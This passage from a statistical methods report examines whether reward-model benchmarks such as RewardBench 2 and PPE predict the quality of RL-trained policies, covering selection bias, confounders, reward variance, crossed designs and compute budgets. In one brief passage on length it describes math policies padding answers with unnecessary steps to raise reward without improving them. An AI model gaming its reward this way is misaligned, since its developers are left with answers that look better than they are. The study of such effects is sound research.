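Twelve metrics and 12 domains give 144 correlation coefficients. If no metric were related to policy quality, about 144 × 0.015 = 2.2 coefficients would still be expected to reach 0.77 or −0.77 by chance. Similarity among the metrics doesn't change this expected number, but it makes chance results cluster, so a block of neighbouring high correlations in a heat map is weaker evidence than it looks.

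Searching many metrics for the best one also exaggerates the correlation of useful metrics. PPE's metrics are probably useful, since most of them measure agreement with human preferences or correct answers. Suppose 20 metrics all have a true correlation of 0.5, and half of the variance in their estimation errors is shared because they use the same nine policies. The best of the 20 would then show a correlation of about 0.8 on average. The team would choose that metric even though it is no better than the other 19, and would expect much better predictions than it will get.

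A paper's tables do not always include every metric that researchers tried. Benchmark developers decide which prompts to filter out, how to weight the domains and whether to count ties. If they look at the policies' results while making these decisions, each version they try counts as another metric in the search. So does a metric that researchers invent to explain a surprising policy, as in *R-Align*.

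### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is to write down one primary metric before training the policies, along with the older metric it has to beat, the correlation coefficient and the significance test. The ordinary p-value is then valid, even if an appendix reports many other metrics. This works only if the benchmark, including its filters and weights, is final by then.

If the search has already happened, a permutation test can correct for it:

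1. Compute the correlation of every metric with the outcome and note the largest in absolute value.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the reward models, leaving each reward model's full set of metric scores together.
3. Recompute all the correlations and note the largest again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest correlation is at least as large as the one observed.

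Because the metric scores stay together, the size of the correction depends on how similar the metrics are. Twenty near-copies of one metric barely raise the p-value, while 20 unrelated metrics raise it about as much as the simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of metrics however similar they are. With nine reward models, significance under Bonferroni requires a correlation of about 0.87 for 20 metrics and 0.93 for 144. The calculation has to include all discarded metrics, or the corrected p-value will still be too low.

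This procedure tests whether the best metric predicts policy quality at all. To show that it predicts better than the second best, the team also needs the paired test, and that test's p-value is too low if the team picked the two metrics after seeing their correlations.

The most convincing remedy is to test the chosen metric on new reward models. The team selects the metric using one set of reward models, then trains policies on a second set and computes only that metric's correlation there. Because the metric wasn't selected on the second set, the selection doesn't inflate this correlation, though its interval is still wide. Splitting the benchmark's prompts in half doesn't remove the inflation, because both halves are compared with the same policies, and chance variation in those policies' results would favour the same metric both times.

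On summarization data from competitions in 2008 and 2009, Bhandari and colleagues found that MoverScore and JS-2 correlated significantly better with human ratings than the other metrics did, using the right test for dependent correlations. That lead didn't hold on different news articles and newer systems that copy sentences from them, where the correlation of both metrics with human ratings was only about 0.1.

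## What must be held fixed, and how far does the result carry?

Besides accuracy, reward models differ in score range, size and preference for long answers, and each of these can change the trained policy. If one of them is correlated with the metric, the metric may correlate with policy quality only because of that difference. A study can hold many of these differences fixed, but each setting it fixes limits where the result applies, because a correlation found with one starting policy and algorithm may not hold with another.

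### Reward scale

PPO with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the starting policy produces two responses equally often and the reward model scores the better one higher by Δ. The optimal policy then favors the better response by e^(Δ/β) to 1. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, it produces the better response 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33. Doubling the reward model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged, but the resulting policy produces the better response 98% of the time, at a divergence of 0.60. A study that didn't put the two reward models on a common scale would attribute this difference to the second reward model, when it comes from an effectively weaker penalty.

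To prevent this, Razin and colleagues had the starting policy write ten responses to each of 500 prompts. They scored all 5,000 responses with every reward model. Before training, they normalized each model's rewards by subtracting the mean of its scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The original version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of responses, so multiplying all rewards by a constant factor has no effect there.

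### The same settings or the same effort

A team usually tunes its learning rate and KL penalty on one reward model, often the one it already uses, and then applies them to all the others. That favours the reward model it tuned on and any that resemble it. Here are invented policy scores for two reward models on a common scale:

| KL penalty | Policy trained with U | Policy trained with V |
|---|---|---|
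| 0.02 | 55 | 53 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.10 | 57 | 61 |

If the team tuned the penalty on U, it trains both policies with a penalty of 0.05, and U wins by two points. But V wins by one point if the team tries all three penalties with each reward model.

Using identical settings shows which reward model works best in a fixed recipe, but a team willing to adjust the recipe needs equal tuning to find which one gives the best policy. Equal tuning means trying the same list of settings, with the same number of runs, for every reward model. The team should pick each reward model's best setting on separate prompts. A team that can run only one setting should at least tune it on a reward model outside the sample.

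Razin and colleagues used identical settings and report that other learning rates and penalties didn't noticeably change the trends. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over several settings, which is closer to equal tuning. They also lowered the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 for reward models from outside the policy's lineage, but these still produced worse policies.

### Distance and length

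The reward model partly determines how far a policy moves from its starting point and how long its answers are, so holding these fixed changes what the test measures.

Policies can rank differently at a fixed distance from the starting policy than after a fixed number of training steps. Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward model that improved its policy slowly. But at any given level of gold reward, that policy was much closer to the starting policy than policies trained on less accurate reward models. It would therefore rank lower after a fixed number of steps, but could rank higher at a fixed distance.

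Length can create a correlation between the metric and policy quality when the benchmark's preferred responses, the reward model and the judge all favour longer text. The problem extends beyond chat. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which policies trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, which raised the reward without improving the answers. A study should record each policy's average length and compute the correlation with and without correcting the outcome for length. If the two differ a lot, length is responsible for much of the result. The corrected figure may not be the right one, because some questions need a longer answer.

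### Reward model size

Larger reward models tend to score higher on benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' best reward model built on Tulu SFT with both preference datasets scored 68.2 at 8 billion parameters and 72.2 at 70 billion. If larger reward models also train better policies, as they did for chat in *Nemotron-Cascade*, the benchmark may predict policy quality only because its scores rise with model size.

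A partial correlation estimates how strongly metric and outcome are related among reward models of equal size. With m for the metric, y for the outcome and s for the logarithm of the parameter count,

r_my·s = (r_my − r_ms·r_ys) / √[(1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_ys²)]

Suppose the metric correlates with the outcome at 0.70, size correlates with the metric at 0.80, and size correlates with the outcome at 0.75. The partial correlation is

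(0.70 − 0.60) / √(0.36 × 0.4375) = 0.10 / 0.397 = 0.25

Most of the 0.70 correlation is therefore associated with model size, which a team can read off the model's name. Controlling for size changes the standard error on Fisher's scale to 1/√(K − 4), because each controlled variable uses up one observation. With 17 reward models, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.25 runs from −0.28 to 0.66. A study with this few reward models can control for one or two variables this way, but not for everything that might matter.

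In PPE, reward model size doesn't explain the correlation between accuracy and Arena Score. The nine reward models have between 7 billion and 340 billion parameters, and size correlates at −0.08 with accuracy and −0.28 with Arena Score. Controlling for size leaves the correlation at 0.71. The 17 reward models in the PPO experiment for RewardBench 2 all have about 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain their results, but the experiment doesn't test whether the benchmark works for larger models.

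Six of the published policies in *R-Align* were trained with reward models of either 8 billion or 14 billion parameters. On HelpSteer3, subtracting the average for each size lowers the correlation between label accuracy and policy performance from 0.81 to 0.72, but hardly changes the correlation between the Fidelity Score and policy performance (0.90 to 0.92). However, at both sizes, the reward model trained on rationales has the highest Fidelity Score and the best policy. Training on rationales could improve policies in ways the score doesn't capture, and six policies are too few to tell whether it does.

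### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Even with every confounder under control, the best reward model may depend on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues trace this to reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary over the responses that a policy π actually writes to a prompt x:

Var = average over responses a from π of [r(x, a) − r̄(x)]²

where r̄(x) is the average score of those responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are and on how often the policy writes each response.

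Suppose a policy writes a good response with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and the reward model scores the good one higher by Δ. The reward variance is p(1 − p)Δ². If training adjusts the log-odds θ = log(p/(1 − p)), the expected reward rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ.

| Probability of the good response | Score difference Δ | Accuracy | Reward variance | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
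| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

In the second row, the reward model ranks the responses correctly but gives a training signal a tenth as strong as in the first. In the third, the reward model is the same as in the first, but the training signal is weak because the policy almost never writes the good response.

Multiplying the scores by ten would fix the second row, but it would not fix a reward model that distinguishes well between prompts but poorly between responses to the same prompt. Such a model might score every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard question low. Its scores would have a wide overall range, so normalizing them over all prompts would leave little difference between responses to the same prompt.

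Razin and colleagues prove that with real language models, low reward variance makes the gradient start small and keeps it from growing quickly enough to help, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The result assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

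They then show that the best reward model can change with the policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent responses, and one reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for B. If a policy writes A 10% of the time and B 0.01% of the time, the reward variance is 0.36 under the first reward model and 0.0004 under the second. The first is therefore better for this policy, and the second is better if the two probabilities are swapped. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not that they are common.

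The argument doesn't apply to best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

### Testing reward variance

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made the perfectly accurate reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. After normalization, the reward variance was between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five trained models, 0.11 for the perfectly accurate one and 0.26 for the gold reward. They trained policies with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

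In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage was temporary, because the gold reward levels off sooner with a learned reward model and may later fall.

They repeated the experiment with other starting policies and another gold model. The table shows each metric's Pearson correlation with the increase in gold reward after one epoch. The second column uses accuracy on pairs of the starting policy's own responses, and the last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy on both those responses and UltraFeedback's.

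| Setup | Reward variance | Accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Accuracy does poorly partly by design, since the sample includes a reward model built to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly. Reducing scores a thousandfold on half the prompts also nearly removes those prompts from training. This reward model is a convincing counterexample to the claim that accuracy is sufficient, but it doesn't show how often real reward models have the same fault. Each correlation uses only six reward models. In the third setup, the five learned reward models had almost the same reward variance, and Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this.

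Experiments with public reward models also show that high reward variance doesn't guarantee a large increase in gold reward. Razin and colleagues trained six starting policies with each of four such models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the largest increase in its own reward for all six policies. It also had the lowest accuracy on their responses, and for four of the policies it produced the smallest increase in gold reward.

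Two of the other reward models, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B, were about equally accurate on the policies' responses. The one with the higher reward variance led to the larger increase in gold reward for four of the six policies. Random guessing would pick the better reward model for at least four of the six about a third of the time. Reward variance is worth measuring, and doing so takes only a few thousand sampled responses, but the evidence that it helps choose between good reward models is weak.

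### Possible reasons for the lineage effect

Reward variance is one possible explanation for why reward models from another lineage produced worse policies in the RewardBench 2 experiment. In a nearly matched comparison, Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on both datasets with the same learning rate and number of epochs, starting one from Tulu SFT and two from Llama Instruct. The policy scored 60.4 with the Tulu-based reward model, and 54.5 and 55.8 with the Llama-based ones. The preference data and main training settings therefore can't explain the difference.

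It also can't come from a general inability to judge Tulu's responses, since the Llama-based reward models gave the best results of all 17 when they selected among 16 of those responses. Their scores are less likely to have been too small, because lowering the KL penalty had the same effect as multiplying them by about 1.5. They could still have been too large.

The remaining explanations are conjecture:

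- The Llama-based reward models may separate Tulu's responses too weakly for efficient training, even though they rank them well. Measuring their reward variance on Tulu's responses would test this without any training.
- They may become less accurate as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which reward models learned implicitly through DPO lost up to 7% accuracy on responses from a different policy. Relabelling responses from later checkpoints would show whether something similar happened here.
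- They may pull the policy towards the style of Llama Instruct, since reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model. The policy would then move further from its starting point without getting better at the nine tests.

Results for the four public reward models show no sign of a general advantage for matching lineages. Compared with the average reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised the gold reward by 0.008 more for the four Llama policies and by 0.015 more for the two Pythia policies. But this comparison is between different pretrained families, whereas Tulu and Llama Instruct are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

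Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model. The matched comparison supports this advice for Tulu, whatever the cause.

### One pipeline gives one estimate

If researchers train all their policies from the same starting policy, they estimate the correlation between the metric and policy quality only for that pipeline. Adding reward models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show how much the correlation changes in other pipelines. To measure that, they need to train each of several starting policies with every reward model (a crossed design), ideally under more than one algorithm.

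Razin and colleagues published a small one. The table shows the increase in gold reward, averaged over three runs. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score, and the last column gives the Pearson correlation between those scores and the four increases in each row.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
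| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 | |
| **RLOO** | | | | | |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.73 |
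| **GRPO** | | | | | |
| Pythia-1B | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.89 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B is clearly the best reward model for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B under RLOO, but it has the lowest average under GRPO, where the differences are within the noise. RewardBench would have seemed useless to a team that studied only this policy under RLOO, but excellent to one that studied only Pythia-2.8B. Each correlation is based on just four reward models, so much of this variation could be due to which four were used.

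The repeated runs allow a more direct test. Under RLOO, an analysis of variance separates each reward model's average advantage across policies from its advantages specific to one policy. The estimated standard deviation is 0.010 for the average advantages, 0.018 for the policy-specific ones, and 0.008 for single runs. By these estimates, a reward model's true advantages with two different policies correlate at only about 0.26. This figure is rough because it comes from only four reward models. Some of the policy-specific variation arises because the choice of reward model matters a lot for Pythia-2.8B but hardly at all for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

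Policy dependence also occurs outside training. Liu and colleagues compared six process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on mathematics problems. They used the reward models with two policies and three methods of selecting or searching for answers. The reward models ranked differently under the two policies. Skywork-PRM-7B had only moderate accuracy on a benchmark of labelled steps, but it came first in four of the six combinations of policy and method. Slow training can't explain these results, because no policy was trained.

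### A mixed model for crossed data

A mixed model estimates the average association and its variation between pipelines together. For reward model k in pipeline p,

y_kp = μ_p + (β + v_p)·m_k + a_k + w_kp

Here μ_p is the average outcome in pipeline p, and β is the average gain in policy quality per point on the metric. The term v_p is how much the slope in pipeline p differs from β, and its standard deviation τ measures how much the slope varies across pipelines. The term a_k captures whatever makes reward model k better or worse in every pipeline than its metric predicts. The remaining term, w_kp, is specific to the combination of reward model and pipeline, and includes training noise.

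If the metric has a variance of 1, the squared standard error of β with K reward models and P pipelines is roughly

σ²_a/K + τ²/P + σ²_w/(KP)

If σ²_a and σ²_w are each 0.5 and τ² is 0.1 (invented values), a study with 36 reward models in one pipeline would report a standard error of √(1/36) = 0.17, because τ can't be estimated from one pipeline. The true standard error of its slope as an estimate of the average slope across pipelines is 0.36. Training with the same 12 reward models in each of three pipelines also takes 36 runs, and has a standard error of 0.30.

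The variation matters even more to a team that wants to use the metric in a new pipeline. In the RLOO data, a ten-point increase on RewardBench is associated with an average increase of 0.009 in the gain, and the slopes for the six policies have a standard deviation of 0.010. If we treat the policies as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average slope is −0.001 to 0.019. The interval for a new policy's slope with the same four reward models is −0.018 to 0.035, so choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score could work well for that policy or could be harmful.

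With only two or three pipelines, τ is almost impossible to estimate, so a study should report each pipeline's slope. Likewise, a study that compares PPO with GRPO should report an average slope for each, since two algorithms can't represent all the others.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial takes years to show whether a drug prolongs life. They would like to use a surrogate endpoint they can measure sooner, such as tumour shrinkage, but a surrogate that correlates with survival isn't always safe to use. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, heart attack patients took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known risk factor for death, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

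The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogate endpoints in 1989. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true endpoint, the two must be related, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about the true endpoint. For reward models, the last condition means that two models with the same metric score should produce equally good policies, whatever their base model or training data. RewardBench 2 fails this test for PPO because of the lineage effect. A small study can show that a metric fails the criterion but can hardly confirm that it passes, since failing to find a remaining difference doesn't prove that there is none.

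In 2000, Marc Buyse, Tomasz Burzykowski and colleagues introduced a less absolute approach that combines many trials. Each trial provides one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the true endpoint. The trial-level association, R²_trial, is the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that the effects on the surrogate explain. For reward models, the counterpart of a trial is a pipeline in which a team trains one policy with a reference reward model and another with a candidate. The candidate's lead on the metric, Δm, corresponds to the effect on the surrogate, and its policy's lead, Δy, corresponds to the effect on the true endpoint.

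Burzykowski and Buyse later added the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a true effect above zero with 95% confidence. Suppose 20 independent comparisons give a slope b of 0.20 policy points per benchmark point, with a standard error SE of 0.05, and the policies' leads scatter around the line with a standard deviation s of 1.5 points. If the line goes through zero, the threshold is

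Δm = t·s / √(b² − t²·SE²) = 2.09 × 1.5 / √(0.040 − 0.011) = 18 points

where t is the critical value for 19 degrees of freedom. A candidate that leads by five points might well be better, but the team couldn't rely on it without training a policy. This is more useful to a team than a correlation, because it is stated in benchmark points. If the slope isn't significantly above zero, no threshold exists. Among the nine good on-policy reward models in RewardBench 2, the slope is negative, so no lead on the benchmark would justify skipping the training run.

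Unlike doctors, who can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions and so randomize, a team can train the same starting policy with every reward model. However, a medical surrogate is measured in the treated patients and may be a step on the way to the true outcome, whereas a benchmark score is measured on the reward model before any policy is trained. A developer can also raise that score by training the reward model on pairs similar to the benchmark's, without improving any policy.

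A drug's effect on a medical surrogate can also differ between trials, which may help explain why the drug works in some groups of patients and not in others. But a reward model's score on a fixed benchmark is the same in every pipeline, so benchmark scores can't explain why the better of two reward models depends on the policy. Only metrics that use the policy's own responses, such as reward variance or accuracy on those responses, could predict that change.

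## What should a study do with a limited compute budget?

A dozen training runs can expose a metric that fails badly, and about thirty can show that a good metric predicts policy quality in one pipeline. Testing it in several pipelines takes about eighty runs. A study can save compute by using smaller policies, shorter runs or other groups' data, but each option relies on an assumption that researchers have barely tested for reward models.

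### What each step costs

Malik and colleagues list the GPU hours for the steps of their RewardBench 2 experiments, which ran mostly on Nvidia H100s. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives GPU hours for more demanding training, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy writes long chains of reasoning about mathematics problems and a program checks its answers. These hours, in the last three rows, aren't directly comparable because they are for newer GB200 GPUs.

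| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Score an 8B reward model on RewardBench 2 | 0.13 (8 minutes) |
| Score a 70B reward model on RewardBench 2 | 0.5 (30 minutes) |
| Pick the best of 16 stored responses to 2,000 prompts with an 8B reward model | about 0.6 (estimate) |
| Train an 8B reward model for one epoch | 64 |
| Train a 70B reward model | 1,280 |
| Train an 8B policy with PPO | 768 (two days on 16 GPUs) |
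| Train an 8B reasoning policy, short comparison run | 3,500–4,000 |
| Train an 8B reasoning policy, long comparison run | 16,000 |
| Train an 8B reasoning policy, longest run | 100,000 |

The best-of-16 estimate assumes the same speed as on the benchmark, where a reward model scores roughly 7,500 responses in eight minutes.

One PPO run uses as much compute as scoring 5,760 reward models on the benchmark, and twelve times as much as training an 8B reward model for one epoch. The compute needed to train new reward models is therefore rarely a reason to repeat runs on old ones. Tuning the KL penalty over three values for each of 12 reward models takes 36 PPO runs, so a team with a small budget should fix one value in advance.

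Collecting human votes can take longer than training the policies. Frick and colleagues limited PPE to nine reward models because of the cost. Each policy appeared in about 2,000 comparisons, and collecting the votes for 12 models took six days. At the same rate, 80 policies would need about 81,000 votes and 40 days. A large study therefore usually has to rely on a judge or a gold reward and use human votes on a few policies as a check.

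### Three designs

The three designs below build on one another, so a team can start with 12 runs and continue if the results justify it. The compute estimates are based on 768 GPU-hours per run.

| | 12 runs | 30 runs | 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models in the main analysis | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Strata | 2 lineages, 5 in each | 2 lineages × 2 data sources, 6 in each | Same as for 30 runs |
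| Damaged controls | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeated runs | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Starting policies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Algorithms | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPU-hours | 9,216 | 23,040 | 61,440 |
| 95% interval around a correlation of 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.92 | 0.41 to 0.86 | 0.41 to 0.86 in each pipeline |
| Strongest claim | The metric fails badly in this pipeline | The metric predicts policy quality in this pipeline, including within groups | The metric predicts policy quality in three named pipelines |

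The intervals treat the reward models as independent, so they are too narrow if members of a lineage resemble one another.

### Twelve runs

With 12 runs, the team should choose five reward models from the policy's own lineage and five from another, with similar metric scores in both groups. It should use the other two runs to train a second policy on the reward model ranked highest by the metric in each lineage, because a claim that the metric fails depends mostly on the policies trained on those two models.

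If the metric is useless, with a true correlation of zero, the 95% interval from ten reward models will exclude a correlation of 0.7 about 63% of the time. That chance rises to 88% if the metric is harmful, with a true correlation of −0.3, but falls to 13% if it is mediocre, with a true correlation of 0.5.

Ten of the 17 runs in the RewardBench 2 data would have been enough to show that the benchmark is a poor guide for choosing between lineages in this pipeline. Five of the ten are models 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, which cover the range of the good on-policy reward models. The other five are models 13–17, whose base model or data don't match the policy. Across these ten, benchmark score and PPO score correlate at −0.78, with an interval of −0.94 to −0.29.

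A team can also report how much it loses by trusting the metric. Shang and colleagues call this loss regret and define it as

regret = 100 × (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best

where R_best is the largest improvement over the starting policy that any of the reward models produces, and R_chosen is the improvement from the one that the metric ranks first. Among the ten reward models in this example, the best improvement is 6.6 points and the benchmark's choice gives 0.4, so the regret is 94%. Picking at random would give an average regret of 37%.

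Ten reward models aren't enough to rank two good metrics. Suppose one metric has an observed correlation of 0.8 with policy quality, the other has 0.6, and the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.8. Williams' test gives t = 1.39 and p = 0.21. If the second metric's correlation with policy quality were 0.7 instead, the p-value would be about 0.5.

### Thirty runs

With 30 runs, the team adds 14 reward models to the original ten, making 24. It uses two more runs for damaged controls, which it leaves out of the main correlation. The team repeats two more runs, which gives four pairs for estimating training noise.

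Such a study would find a significant correlation about 98% of the time if the true correlation were 0.7 and about 71% of the time if it were 0.5, compared with 63% and about 30% for the smaller design. After subtracting the means of the four strata, a within-group correlation of 0.7 would have an interval of 0.38 to 0.87, so the team can check that differences between lineages don't explain the result. The team can't estimate the correlation within a single stratum precisely, since six reward models with a correlation of 0.7 give an interval of −0.26 to 0.96.

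A study can now distinguish between two metrics if their correlations with policy quality differ enough. If the metrics again have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, observed correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with policy quality give p = 0.025, while 0.8 and 0.7 give p = 0.24.

### Eighty runs

The team can use the 50 additional runs for new pipelines or new reward models. In the design in the table, it trains on the same 24 reward models in two more pipelines and repeats one run in each. One new pipeline differs from the original only in its starting policy, and the other differs only in its algorithm.

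Each pipeline's interval is no narrower than with 30 runs, but the team can see whether the metric works in all three. If the slope is clearly positive in two pipelines and clearly negative in the third, the team knows not to trust the metric in a new pipeline without testing it there. Three positive slopes are encouraging, but three pipelines are too few to estimate how often the metric would fail in others.

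A team that will only ever use one pipeline should instead train once on each of 72 reward models and use the remaining eight runs for repeats. This narrows the interval around a correlation of 0.7 to between 0.56 and 0.80. It is also the only one of these designs that could distinguish between two good metrics. A difference between correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 would give p = 0.03, provided that the team named both metrics in advance.

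### Training where two metrics disagree

A team comparing two metrics can score a large pool of reward models with both, then train policies mainly on the ones the metrics rank differently, because only those can show which metric is better.

Malik and colleagues tested their 17 reward models on both RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preference pairs. The published scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.89 across all 17 models, but only at 0.46 across the 14 with correct labels. Those 14 models form 91 pairs. The two benchmarks rank 57 of these pairs in the same order and 31 in the opposite order, and the other three are ties.

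| Pairs of reward models | PPE ranks the policies correctly | RewardBench 2 ranks the policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 pairs on which the benchmarks disagree | 27 | 4 |
| 57 pairs on which they agree | 13 | 13 |

A study limited to the pairs on which PPE and RewardBench 2 disagree would overrate PPE, which is right on 87% of them. When the benchmarks agree, both are wrong on 44 of 57 pairs, and PPE accuracy correlates with the PPO scores at −0.29 across the 14 reward models. PPE predicts the PPO scores better than RewardBench 2 does here, but still poorly. The 31 disagreements also share the same 14 policies, so they aren't independent.

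Choosing reward models this way therefore tests which metric is better, assuming at least one is useful. To check that assumption, a team should pick about a third of its reward models without regard to whether the metrics disagree on them, and use only those to estimate each metric's correlation with policy quality.

### Scoring many, training few

Scoring 100 reward models on the benchmark and with best-of-16 would take about 70 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of one PPO run. The team can then group the reward models by lineage, benchmark score and best-of-16 result, and train policies on some chosen at random from each group.

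The best-of-16 results should help decide which reward models to train on, but they shouldn't replace the trained policies. Across the 14 correctly labelled reward models in RewardBench 2, the best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at −0.54. A team that kept only the best performers under best-of-16 would have kept the Llama-based reward models, which produced the worst policies of the 14.

Drawing more heavily from the extremes than from the middle makes the slope more precise but exaggerates the correlation. If a metric correlates with policy quality at 0.5 in the pool, and the training sample is 1.5 times as spread out on the metric, the expected correlation in the sample is

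1.5 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.25 + 2.25 × 0.25) = 0.65

If some reward models were more likely to be selected than others, the team can correct for this by weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if the team drew 2 of 20 reward models from one stratum and 5 of 10 from another, the weights are 10 and 2. The correction works only if every reward model in the pool had some chance of selection.

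### How often do small runs pick the winner?

The best evidence on small stand-ins comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large text collection. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can predict which collection will produce the best larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections with three random seeds. They measured decision accuracy, the share of collection pairs for which the small models identify the one that produces the better larger model.

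Ranking the collections with 150-million-parameter models gave the correct order for about 80% of the 300 pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute of the large models. This corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.6, or a Pearson correlation of about 0.81 if the scores are normally distributed. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several small model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size.

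Decision accuracy depended heavily on the test. Small models were good predictors on easy science questions but almost useless on a set of yes/no questions. Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how widely scores were spread across the collections relative to how much they varied between seeds. On two coding tests that were too hard for the small models, counting correct solutions predicted almost nothing, but using the probability the models assigned to the correct solution raised decision accuracy to about 80%. A study with small policies might similarly make better predictions with a gold reward than with the share of problems solved.

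Nobody has run a comparable experiment with a large set of reward models, but data from Razin and colleagues allow a small check. They used RLOO to train three smaller policies and a larger relative of each with four public reward models. When two reward models were ranked by the gain they produced, the ranking was the same for the smaller and larger policy in 13 of 17 comparisons, excluding one tie.

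| Smaller policy | Larger policy | Pairs in the same order | Same best reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | 4 of 6 | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 3 of 5 | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6 of 6 | Yes |

The overall rate of 76% looks similar to the pretraining result, but the larger policies were only about three times the size of the smaller ones, and the same four reward models appear in every row. In two of the three cases, a team relying on the small policy would also have chosen the wrong reward model.

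Even if small policies are a good stand-in for large ones, testing a metric only on small policies leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the metric correlates at 0.7 with the small-policy results, which correlate at 0.81 with the large-policy results. If the changes between the two sizes are unrelated to the metric, its correlation with the large-policy results is 0.7 × 0.81 ≈ 0.57. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.99. The team therefore needs some large policies too, for example six trained on reward models that cover the metric's range.

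### How small can a policy be?

Shang and colleagues used small policies, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which made an unusually large study possible. They trained four policies with 13 reward models, three times each, for a total of 156 runs. The Spearman correlations between their versions of accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.4 is −0.22 to 0.79. With the same 156 runs, they could have trained each policy once with each of 39 reward models, which would have narrowed the interval to 0.08 to 0.64.

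Much smaller policies can fail for reasons unrelated to the metric. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained 15 combinations of model and text collection with PPO, using models of 70 to 500 million parameters. They found three recurring failures:

- Standard software silently froze the LoRA parameters, the small set of added weights that training was supposed to change.
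- A low-precision number format caused overflow in the ratios that PPO uses to limit each step.
- Errors in the reward model made some policies collapse.

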